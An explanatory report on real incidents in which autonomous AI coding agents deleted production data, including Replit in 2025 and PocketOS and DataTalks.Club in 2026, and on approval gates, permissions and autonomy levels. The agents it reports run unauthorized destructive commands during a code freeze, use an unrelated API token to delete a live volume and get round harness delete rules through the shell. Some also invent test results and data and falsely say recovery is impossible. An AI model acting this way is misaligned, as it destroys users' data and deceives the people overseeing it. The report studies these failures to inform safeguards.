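# Failures of autonomous AI agents in real use and what they show about human authorization

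## Agents, permissions and human approval

An AI agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's entire home directory. On the command line, a bare tilde is shorthand for that directory, and the agent had failed to mark the character as part of a file name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 290 public reports of agents misusing files, collected from the two years up to March 2026.

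An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, whereas a chatbot only answers. Agents now write software, sort mailboxes, spend money and drive cars, often without anyone approving the individual steps. When an agent does damage, the point at which a person could have stopped it depends on how the agent acts, what the software around it allows, and what its user had agreed to.

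### The agent loop

Most of these agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open or change a file by itself. A separate program, the harness, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and determines when to prompt the user for approval.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request for an action such as running a command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call.

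The AI developer Anthropic gives a small example in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests the contents of two files, an edit to one of them and another test run, which passes. The software takes these five actions in response to one typed line, before the model writes anything to the user. Long sessions run to hundreds of iterations, and the agent usually has all the user's privileges on the machine.

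The model works from that growing prompt and can only process a limited amount of text. As the prompt nears the limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, a process called context compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in this process. Zhong and colleagues counted 28 reports in which a user's instruction was no longer in the agent's working record.

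An approval gate makes an action wait until a person allows it. The obvious place for one is between the model's tool call and the harness's execution of it. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of the call and typically tries another route or reports that it is stuck. Gates can also come before or after this point. Claude Code has a mode in which edits normally wait until the user has approved a written plan. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them, and the agent cannot commit them itself.

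A permission check on tool calls can stop only the actions that the harness recognizes. Harnesses can check each use of their built-in tools for reading and writing files, but they also offer a shell tool that runs any command, and there a filter can check only the command's text. In 77 of the 290 reports, the shell provided a way around the rules on built-in tools. For instance, when a harness blocked its own delete function, the agent could run the ordinary `rm` command.

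### Permission and authorization

An agent has permission to do whatever the technical system lets it do, but it is authorized to do only what the person in charge has agreed to. For example, giving an agent the ability to delete a file does not authorize it to delete that file.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. The deleted messages were promotions, and Emily has lost nothing. The agent had access to the mailbox, so it broke no technical rule, but it made a decision that she had kept for herself. An action that an agent is able but not authorized to take is an out-of-authorization action, whether or not it does harm.

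For testing, Zhang and colleagues write each delegation as a contract that consists of the user's instruction, a set of criteria for completing the task, and a set of actions that fall outside the instruction. An agent completes the task if it meets at least one of the criteria, and it exceeds its authorization if it takes at least one of the excluded actions. The two are judged independently, so an agent can complete the task and exceed its authorization in the same run. In one test, the user wanted a programming error diagnosed and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent published sensitive code in a forum reply under the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

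Product settings mostly concern permission. OpenAI divides Codex's controls into a sandbox mode, which sets what the agent is technically able to do, and an approval policy, which sets when it must ask. Neither records what the user meant, which users express in ordinary language, and that is vague. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

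Under Anthropic's rule, the user's words determine what an agent is authorized to do, and anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. An agent chooses nearly every command it runs, and users don't want to name each one, so applying the rule to everything would be unworkable. Anthropic therefore exempts reading files and editing inside the project, and applies the rule to actions that could do more damage.

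The company also distinguishes two kinds of failure that look alike from outside. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, for example by using a password it found. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The tilde deletion was an honest mistake. Clearer instructions may restrain an overeager agent, but they do little for one that is wrong about what its own command will do.

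### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have classified automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment to the levels now used for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

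| Level | User's role | Where a human decision comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent acts on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the work; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for feedback and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs credentials or reaches a consequential action |
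| 5 | Observer | Nowhere, apart from an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a crude one that runs calculations unattended in the background has a lot. When an agent fails, an inadequate model is therefore a different diagnosis from having nobody in a position to check the agent, and a developer can act on the second without changing the model.

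Coding agents let users choose their place on this scale. OpenAI's listed policies for Codex include `untrusted`, which makes the agent ask before running any command outside a trusted set; `on-request`, which makes it ask when it needs to leave its sandbox; and `never`, which removes the prompts. Claude Code's modes range from Manual, which asks before most edits, commands and network connections, to a bypass mode, which skips nearly all of these prompts. Users also move along the scale during a task when they answer a prompt with "don't ask again".

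Auto mode sits between Claude Code's extremes, with a second model reviewing the agent's actions in place of the user. It became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic has since made it the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic justified the change partly by citing approval fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in when someone must approve many routine actions, as users were approving 97% of prompts. In auto mode, a person normally gets involved only when a rule requires it, when the agent asks, or after the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

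*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of such scales, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. That is right if full autonomy means level 5, where the user can intervene only by switching the agent off. A looser definition is more useful for studying failures. Under it, an agent operates fully autonomously when no human decision comes between the assignment of a task and a consequential action. Full autonomy is common by that standard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in bypass mode around June 2026. Users in those sessions could interrupt the agent if they were watching, but it did almost everything without waiting for their approval.

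### Reversible and irreversible actions

The harm from a missing approval step depends on whether anyone can undo the action. When Anthropic graded harm in real sessions, it gave a fully reversible change to a scratch file a 0, the deletion of rows from a production database a 7, and company-wide, irreversible harm, such as a leak of all the company's source code, a 10. A production database is the live one that customers use, rather than a copy for development or testing. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted such a database in July 2025.

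Losses are often permanent. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were unrecoverable. More than half of the unrecoverable cases were total losses, such as personal files with no backup.

The same command can fall into any of these groups. For example, deleting a project folder is only a nuisance if a copy exists elsewhere, but otherwise it is permanent. Programmers tend to rely on version control, which stores earlier states of a project, and Anthropic's auto mode allows edits inside a project because users can review them in version control. But version control doesn't cover uncommitted work or files the user has told it to ignore, and Git, a popular system, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can also delete.

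Some effects, such as the leak of a password, cannot be undone. Zhong and colleagues therefore propose letting the agent change files freely within the staging area, where changes are easy to undo, and having the system ask a person beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a secret key.

### What the evidence can bear

Most accounts of agent failures come from the injured user or from the vendor. Of the 290 file reports, 205 were issues filed on the code-hosting site GitHub, and most of the others came from social media, product forums and blogs. Zhang and colleagues, who built their tests from 44 documented cases, acknowledge that their sources may reflect which failures people write up and share. A user who has lost data has good reason to publish, and some reason to play down a safeguard they had switched off. A vendor has access to the logs but also an interest in defending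 its product. The examples from Anthropic's incident log, for instance, appeared in an article presenting the feature meant to block them. These interests don't make the accounts false, and a published command history is good evidence of what an agent did. Either party's view of what would have prevented the failure is much weaker evidence.

An agent's explanation of why it did something destructive is weak evidence of the cause. Users often ask for one, and the reply can read like a confession. One agent that had ignored its standing rules wrote that it gets focused on the problem and skips checking them. According to Bolin's description of the loop, the harness adds the user's question to the conversation so far, and the model generates a new reply from the whole text. That text normally includes the commands and their results, so the reply may well be accurate about what happened. But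 the text contains no record of the computation that led the model to choose one command over another.

Codex does carry the model's earlier written reasoning forward, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that such reasoning need not reflect what drove the action. They also hold that it can be impossible in practice to determine why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan. Agents' statements are unreliable on simpler matters too. Among the file reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologized in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, with fabricated test results or invented recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call these false accounts lying, which presumes an intent that a transcript cannot establish.

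In March 2026, Anthropic described the classifier that reviews an agent's actions in auto mode. It received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when the prose and the tools' output were left in. Anyone reconstructing an incident has the same reason to give the agent's commands more weight than its apology.

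### Four questions for each case

1. **What was unusual in the situation?** For the agent that deleted the home directory, it was a file whose name the command line reads as something else.

2. **What was the agent authorized to do?** The answer has to come from what the user said before the event. The agent's permissions do not settle it, and neither do the wishes that the user formed after seeing the damage.

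3. **Did a human gate exist, and did the action reach it?** One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear away duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The product had a safeguard, and the user had removed it for a sensible-looking reason. That differs from a product that offers no gate, and from an agent that gets around one through the shell.

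4. **Could a person at the gate have seen the error?** Approval prompts usually show a command and leave its effects to the reader's imagination. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, yet approving it authorizes whatever code that file contains. In the tilde case the error would have been on the screen, as a missing escape or pair of quotation marks. A programmer reading slowly might have caught it. Someone who knew only that a file called "~" had to go would have seen a command that appeared to do exactly that.

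## The Replit agent that deleted a live database (July 2025)

Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he tried to build a commercial app, without a developer, to match company founders with executives. He used Replit, a platform on which users describe an app in plain language and an agent writes, tests and publishes it. This is known as vibe coding. On the ninth day he reported that the agent had deleted the app's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

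### Nine days in July

Lemkin posted about the trial almost daily, so the order of events is fairly clear. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates day 4 of the trial to 13 July. He was delighted at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had a prototype within hours and on day 7 called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. In three and a half days he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan.

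By then the agent was misbehaving. According to Gizmodo, it had built a fake algorithm alongside the real one to make the app appear to work, and on day 7 it described its own conduct in its messages as "lazy and deceptive". On day 8, 17 July, Lemkin complained that it kept covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and that it had lied about a unit test, an automatic check of one small piece of code.

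The deletion came late on day 8 or overnight, which probably explains why some reports date it to day 8 and others to day 9. In his post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that the core pages had been rewritten and greatly improved by the end of the previous day, and that the agent then deleted the database. According to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent told him that the system had worked when he last logged in but that the database now appeared empty.

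Lemkin then asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent answered yes and said the loss covered records for 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Asked to rate the severity of what it had done, it answered 95 out of 100.

### One database, and a freeze that existed only in words

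At the time, Replit apps used a single database for both development and live customer data, as the company acknowledged in an announcement carried by the aggregator PulseAugur. Any database command the agent ran while building the app could therefore change the live records.

The command the agent named afterwards was `npm run db:push`, which runs Drizzle, a tool that manages a database's structure. A push compares the tables described in the app's code with those in the database, then alters the database to match the code. If the code no longer lists a table, the push can delete that table and every record in it. This is usually harmless on a development copy, because its records are test data. Prisma, which makes a similar tool, traces most data loss caused by agents to a handful of commands that change a database's structure.

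Software teams can enforce a code freeze by locking the repository or withdrawing the right to publish. Lemkin could only give instructions, either in the chat or in a file called `replit.md`. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the file told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change before implementing it. The agent therefore had no authorization for a database push, but its technical permissions had not changed. The platform did not hold back tool calls when a user declared a freeze, so the agent ran the command without asking anyone.

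Written instructions had some effect. In SaaStr's *The Complete Guide to Vibe Coding*, Lemkin recommends adding "NO CHANGES WITHOUT ASKING" to every prompt and estimates that this cuts unwanted changes by roughly 80%. The figure is one user's impression, and he adds that the effect fades if the user stops repeating the instruction for even a few prompts. Such a reduction helps when the unwanted change is a rearranged page, but it is poor protection for a company's only copy of its live data.

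Lemkin's eleven warnings are the best-known detail of the case, but what they were about is less certain than most retellings suggest. SaaStr says that the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register quotes Lemkin on the warnings directly after describing a different offence, in which the agent created a 4,000-record database of fictional people. Either way, a twelfth warning would only have added text to the same prompt. On 20 July he tried another freeze, and the agent broke it seconds after he had posted that such freezes could not be enforced.

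Even a crude approval prompt would probably have stopped this push, provided Lemkin had not already got into the habit of approving requests without reading them. He had forbidden all changes during the freeze, so he could have refused any request to make one without understanding the command. On an ordinary day he might well have approved it, because the text `npm run db:push` does not mention deletion and he did not know that development and live work shared a database.

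### Invented results and a false statement about recovery

Lemkin had no developer to check the code, so he depended on what the agent reported. Test results are one of the few ways a non-programmer can judge whether a change worked, and he could no longer trust them. The invented data therefore undermined his oversight of the agent as well as the quality of its work.

In his guide, Lemkin suggests that after an agent has tried several ways to build a feature and failed, it makes up data so that the feature looks finished. For example, an agent that cannot connect to the real user database may fill the screen with thousands of made-up users. Lemkin's explanation, that training rewards helpfulness, is a guess, but the pattern is useful to anyone supervising an agent.

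Several accounts describe these fabrications as a cover-up of the deletion. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, says that the agent fabricated data to hide its error. But in Lemkin's dated posts, the fake data and test reports came before the deletion and concealed bugs. After the deletion, the agent told him that the database looked empty and, when he asked, said that it was responsible.

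The agent did make one serious false statement after the deletion, when it told Lemkin that it had destroyed all earlier versions of the database and that Replit could not roll a database back. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune says that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both say the data came back, so the OECD entry is also wrong to record a permanent loss.

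The agent may have made the false statement without intending to deceive. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that it had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, and a model without the relevant facts can still produce a confident answer. Lemkin did have access to those facts, though, because Replit had already explained in its quick-start guide that a rollback reverses database changes, as The Stack points out. If he had believed the agent and given up, his decision, based on bad information, would have made a recoverable deletion permanent.

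### Did the agent panic?

The agent's after-the-fact replies are weak evidence of why it deleted the database. The usual explanation, also given in SaaStr's own account, is that the agent saw empty query results, panicked and ran a destructive command. The word "panicked", which SaaStr puts in quotation marks, comes from the agent's replies when Lemkin demanded an explanation, and his question already contained the main accusations. At least one factual claim in the replies is also dubious. The agent said it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been working with it for nine days.

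The order of events is also unclear. In the message quoted by heise online, the agent said it ran the push because the database already appeared empty. If the records were already gone, some earlier action had deleted them. If they were still there, the first queries must have come back empty for another reason, such as a faulty connection, and the push then deleted the records.

The agent's own messages do not settle which. According to 80 Level, the agent said that Drizzle had reported "No changes detected", which would suggest that the push had nothing to alter. But *AI Coding Tool Deleted Entire Live Database During Code Freeze* (Kicevski, 2025) relays a list of steps, also from the agent, in which existing tables were dropped and replaced with empty ones. The two accounts are hard to reconcile if they describe the same command.

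Masad's statement confirms that Replit's agent deleted data from the production database while working in development. It does not identify the command or explain the empty results. The screenshots Lemkin published mostly show the agent's confession, not a log of its commands.

If the push did do the damage, the agent may have been attempting an ordinary repair rather than panicking. An agent that finds a development database empty will often try to rebuild its tables by pushing the structure from the code. This is normal in development but disastrous on a live database. This reading is an inference too, but it assumes only that the agent treated an unexpected result as a bug to fix, as coding agents usually do. It also suggests a practical remedy, since a platform can deny a model write access to live data but can't be configured to keep it calm.

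Heise online reports that Lemkin was apparently using Claude 4 Sonnet instead of the more expensive Opus 4. A stronger model might have checked before acting, but the platform would still have given it the same access.

### Lemkin's share of the fault

On whether the shared database was its own fault, SaaStr says the team had never imagined that preview and live work would use the same one. That is a reasonable defence for a customer of a product sold to people who cannot code. The defence is weaker for the code freeze, because SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, wrote on 18 July that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". He therefore knew before the deletion that the instruction was unreliable, and he kept working with live records.

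Lemkin was more self-critical about recovery. He told Fortune that with hindsight "the same things would have happened", but that he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion and found it was wrong. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* lists trusting an agent's claims without verifying them among his five main mistakes, along with choosing too complex a project and leaving security until too late. In his earlier guide, he tells beginners to practise rolling back on the first day, while little is at stake.

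One of his precautions, which the guide recommends, was to fork a stable app and experiment in the copy. This was less safe than it looked. According to Replit's documentation, a fork under the older database system kept the original's database connection, so the two apps had separate code but shared the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026.

SaaStr later reported that he had kept using Replit, along with Claude Code, and had shipped more than ten production apps since that summer.

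### What Replit changed

Within days, Masad announced the separation of development and production databases, which Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes as a beta release. The agent can now edit the development database but can read the production one only through a copy. This limits the damage during ordinary work without involving anyone. When the user publishes, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy of the live system, and applies the changes only after the user approves. The user therefore has far more information when deciding than the text of a command alone would provide.

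Users can undo some of this protection. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user found the separation "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Others suggested pointing the live app at the development database, or having the agent write a script to push development data into production. The change covers only databases that Replit manages. Agents elsewhere could still reach live data, as the PocketOS deletion showed in 2026.

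**Easier restoration.** Replit improved its checkpoints, which save the code, the conversation and the database together, and Masad advertised a one-click restore. This limits damage after the fact, but nobody has to approve the damaging action beforehand; a person only decides whether to restore. A rollback also discards everything done since the checkpoint, so an app that has taken orders in the meantime could lose them. Plushcap (2025), summarising a post from that December, says that Replit wants to use reversible copies to expand what autonomous agents can safely do, which would leave fewer decisions to people.

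The agent can now consult Replit's internal documentation. This adds no gate, but the agent should give better answers about recovery to a user who is deciding what to do after a failure, which is where Lemkin nearly went wrong.

In September 2025, Replit responded to the complaint about freezes by launching Plan mode. According to Replit's *Plan Mode* (2025), the agent could discuss and list tasks without changing the app's code or data. It began work only when the user clicked "Start building", which restored a human decision. Lemkin had wanted to keep asking questions during his freeze, and Plan mode would have let him. As SaaStr noted, it would not have frozen anything once building resumed.

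The gate was also unreliable. Until a fix described in Replit's *April 3, 2026* (2026), switching Plan mode on in the middle of a conversation had no effect, and the user got no warning. In the forum thread *Plan vs Build in the new Replit UI*, users complained that they couldn't tell which mode they were in, and one reported that the agent was making changes in Plan mode.

Replit has since retired the switch and now instructs users to ask for a plan in ordinary language and to "say explicitly when you want a plan without changes". A user who wants the agent to leave the app's code unchanged must again rely on a sentence in a prompt, as Lemkin did. If the agent ignores it, any damage would now probably be to the development copy, which a checkpoint can restore.

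## The PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deletions (March and April 2026)

Separating test data from live data, as Replit did, protects the live data only if the agent has no credentials that reach it. In early 2026, two agents with such credentials deleted databases. One database belonged to PocketOS, a small software company, and the other to DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. In each case the backups the owner could see disappeared too, and the hosting company later restored the data from a copy the owner could not see.

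PocketOS lost its database on Friday 24 April. The DataTalks.Club deletion happened on the night of 26 February, and the press reported it in March.

### From a login problem to a deleted volume

Car rental firms and similar businesses use PocketOS to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the day after the deletion. He says the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

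The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one a service required, and tried to fix this by deleting a volume. A volume is a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Deleting one required an API token, a string of characters that software presents in place of a username and password. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request that identified the volume by a code. The volume held the live database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

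It is unclear how the agent picked the live volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the staging and live environments shared the volume. Neither Crane nor Railway says whether the environments shared it or the agent used the wrong code.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete any volume or to use a token meant for domains, so neither action was authorized. In Anthropic's terms, the agent was overeager, and it also made an honest mistake about what its request would affect.

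The agent also had written rules. Its reply quotes one that forbids destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requests them, and Crane says this fits both Cursor's standing instructions to the model and his own project's rules. Taken literally, the rule covers version control, not cloud storage. A careful programmer would apply it to a database anyway, but it protects the database only if the model does the same. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the services that receive an agent's requests have to enforce the limits.

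He also holds Cursor responsible, because its documentation advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying a production environment. But he does not say whether he had set Cursor to run shell commands without asking. Cursor would be much more at fault if its approval step failed than if he had turned that step off.

A prompt might well have saved the database, since Crane had not asked for any deletion and the word `volumeDelete` is clear. But he could not have told from the volume's code that it was the live one, so a user who had accepted the idea of clearing out a test volume could have approved the request.

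### Why the token worked

Railway gave its own account a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab says the token had account scope, the widest available. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token reaches everything the user has, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches a single environment within one project. Outside apps can also ask a user for specific permissions. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

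Crane had claimed that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. He was wrong about environments, but he seems to have been right about operations. On Railway's forum, the user mariocodesforfun asked about read-only access and learned that a token inherits the permissions of the user who creates it. Another user in the thread later asked for a read-only token to use with AI agents.

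The token's lack of limits on operations matters more than Railway's explanation suggests. PocketOS wanted the token for managing domains, and a company's public domains normally point to its live environment. A project token for that environment would have kept the agent out of the rest of the account, but if it allowed every operation there, the agent could still have deleted the live volume. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion.

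The request needed no confirmation because Railway had designed its API for scripts, such as those that test and publish new code automatically. Nobody is at hand to answer a prompt when a script runs, so Railway carried out any authenticated request at once. When people deleted something through the dashboard, the web page where they manage their services, Railway scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and let them undo it in the meantime. This delay was a good protection against such an accident, but the API that the agent used did not have it.

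Crane was especially angry that, the day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a new connection for AI agents, which he says rests on the same authorization model. Abdelwahab replies that the connection uses short-lived tokens, that users choose which projects it can reach, and that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The last claim goes too far, because PocketOS's agent did its damage by finding a token on disk and calling the API directly. An agent with the safer connection could do the same if such a token were still on disk.

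### What PocketOS lost, and for how long

The backups seemed to disappear along with the volume. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane says Railway kept the backups inside the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab says the request set off a cascading deletion, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Either way, Crane had no recent backup available to restore.

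Crane fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect their vehicles, and the firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from PocketOS but still existed in its payment system, which kept billing them.

When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. It restored the database the next day, Sunday 26 April. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes from when they made contact. Railway used the offsite disaster backups it keeps for events such as a data center failure.

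Abdelwahab says that PocketOS has all its data back, and Crane announced the recovery without mentioning any missing data. PocketOS therefore appears to have lost no data permanently. It was without access to three months of records for about two days, and its customers spent a Saturday on emergency paperwork.

Much of the disagreement in the press comes from accounts based on Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Crane's post places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, and both Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database give 24 April. Leib, however, describes Sunday as the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted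 company's entire database* (2026) shows Crane's message about the recovery dated 27 April, probably because of a time zone difference.

### A missing inventory at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, teaches Terraform, the tool used to delete his database. Terraform builds and changes cloud systems from text files in which the user lists the servers, databases and networks. The command `terraform plan` shows the changes needed for the cloud to match the list, and `terraform apply` makes them.

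Terraform also keeps a state file, which lists the real resources it manages. Without that file, it has no record that anything exists, so it plans to build the whole system again. The command `terraform destroy` deletes the resources listed in the file, so it does little harm if the list is nearly empty but removes a live system if the file lists that system's resources.

Grigorev described the incident in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He decided to add the site to the Terraform setup that already ran the DataTalks.Club course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

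He had recently changed computers and assumed the state file was in online storage, but it was still on the old machine. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says the plan listed about a hundred new resources where he expected five or six. The agent was already applying it, because he had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts. He stopped the command, but it had already created some duplicates of the live system.

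Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he fetched an archive containing the real state file from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, replacing the state file that listed the duplicates with the one for the live system. Grigorev did not notice.

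The agent then had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates one at a time and switched to `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created them and could remove them more cleanly. That would have been true a few minutes earlier, but by then the command also covered the course platform, and it deleted the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

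Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake caused the duplicates, but it would not have destroyed the live system on its own. While the real state file was missing, `terraform destroy` could have removed only what the agent had just built. The live system became vulnerable when the correct file arrived during the cleanup.

### What Grigorev had approved

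Grigorev's two accounts differ slightly on how the agent came to run `terraform destroy`. In the newsletter, the agent said it would run the command, and he did not stop it because the reasoning looked logical. In the interview, he remembers the agent suggesting it and himself thinking, "Let's nuke it." In both accounts, he knew about the command beforehand and accepted it.

However, he had not agreed to what the agent did. He says in the interview that he had told it not to touch production, to delete only the new resources, and to show him the list first. He does not mention seeing a list before the destroy command. He consented to the command based on a belief about the state file that the agent's own action had made false.

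Normally `terraform destroy` lists everything it is about to delete and waits for the user to type "yes". In his timeline, Grigorev blames an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. The list would have included the production database, and he would probably have spotted it, because about an hour earlier he had caught the first error by noticing that a list of resources was far too long.

Nothing in Crane's account suggests that anyone at PocketOS knew about the deletion before it happened, so even a crude confirmation prompt could have helped. Grigorev was watching, and he understood the command better than most users would. Asking him whether to run `terraform destroy` would have added little, because he had already decided to. He needed to know which resources the command would delete.

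Grigorev says he would not have made the mistake by hand, because he would never have unpacked the production state into the working folder and then run a destroy command. This is plausible, since someone who does both steps would remember the first when deciding on the second. Here the agent did the unpacking, and Grigorev judged the command without knowing that the folder held the production state.

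### Backups that die with the original

Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. Then he found that the backups were gone too. AWS support told him that the deletion request had covered the database and all its snapshots. He had not known that deleting a database could also delete its snapshots, though he had run the system for years.

He upgraded his AWS support contract to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff found one snapshot that he could not see from his account, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) says that he lost the data, but the loss was temporary.

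A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it with the same access, or the same command, that deletes the original. Neither owner had a recent backup of his own that met this test. Both depended on a copy that the hosting company kept for its own purposes, and such copies do not cover every accident. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that the two cases were very different because PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps snapshots for that situation.

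A Swedish television production lost its finished edit and had no spare copy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* blamed an agent for the loss in October 2026, but the broadcaster, TV4, found that human error and a failed backup had caused it, with no AI involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the raw footage survived, so the season could be cut again, though this delayed it until 2027.

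### The dispute over blame

Some readers complained that Crane blamed everyone except PocketOS. In a reply quoted by PC Gamer, he compared himself to a driver who had paid for airbags that did not exist. The comparison works for the token, since Railway admitted steering customers towards broad access, but less well for the backups. Crane calls the warning about wiped volumes "buried" in the documentation, but a company that holds other firms' bookings has reason to look for it and to keep a recent copy of its data with someone else.

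Users on Railway's forum were divided too. In sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person wrote that customers would be fine if they did not leave a production key in a random file. Another wanted tokens with narrower scopes. Both precautions would help, but the first assumes that people know what each key can do. Crane says he would never have stored this one if he had known what it could do.

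Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API that lacked delayed deletion. That description is accurate but understates Railway's role. Railway decided how that part of the API worked, and it had already added delayed deletion to its dashboard. It could have prevented most of the harm more easily than anyone else, because a delay works regardless of why the request was made or who left the token on disk.

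Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from the agent's makers, Cursor and Anthropic, when it covered the recovery. Crane stresses that he had paid for the best model and written explicit safety rules, as vendors advise. His case shows that this setup can fail, though one incident cannot show how often. The agent chose to use a token from an unrelated file for a deletion that nobody wanted, and better access controls at Railway would not have corrected that choice.

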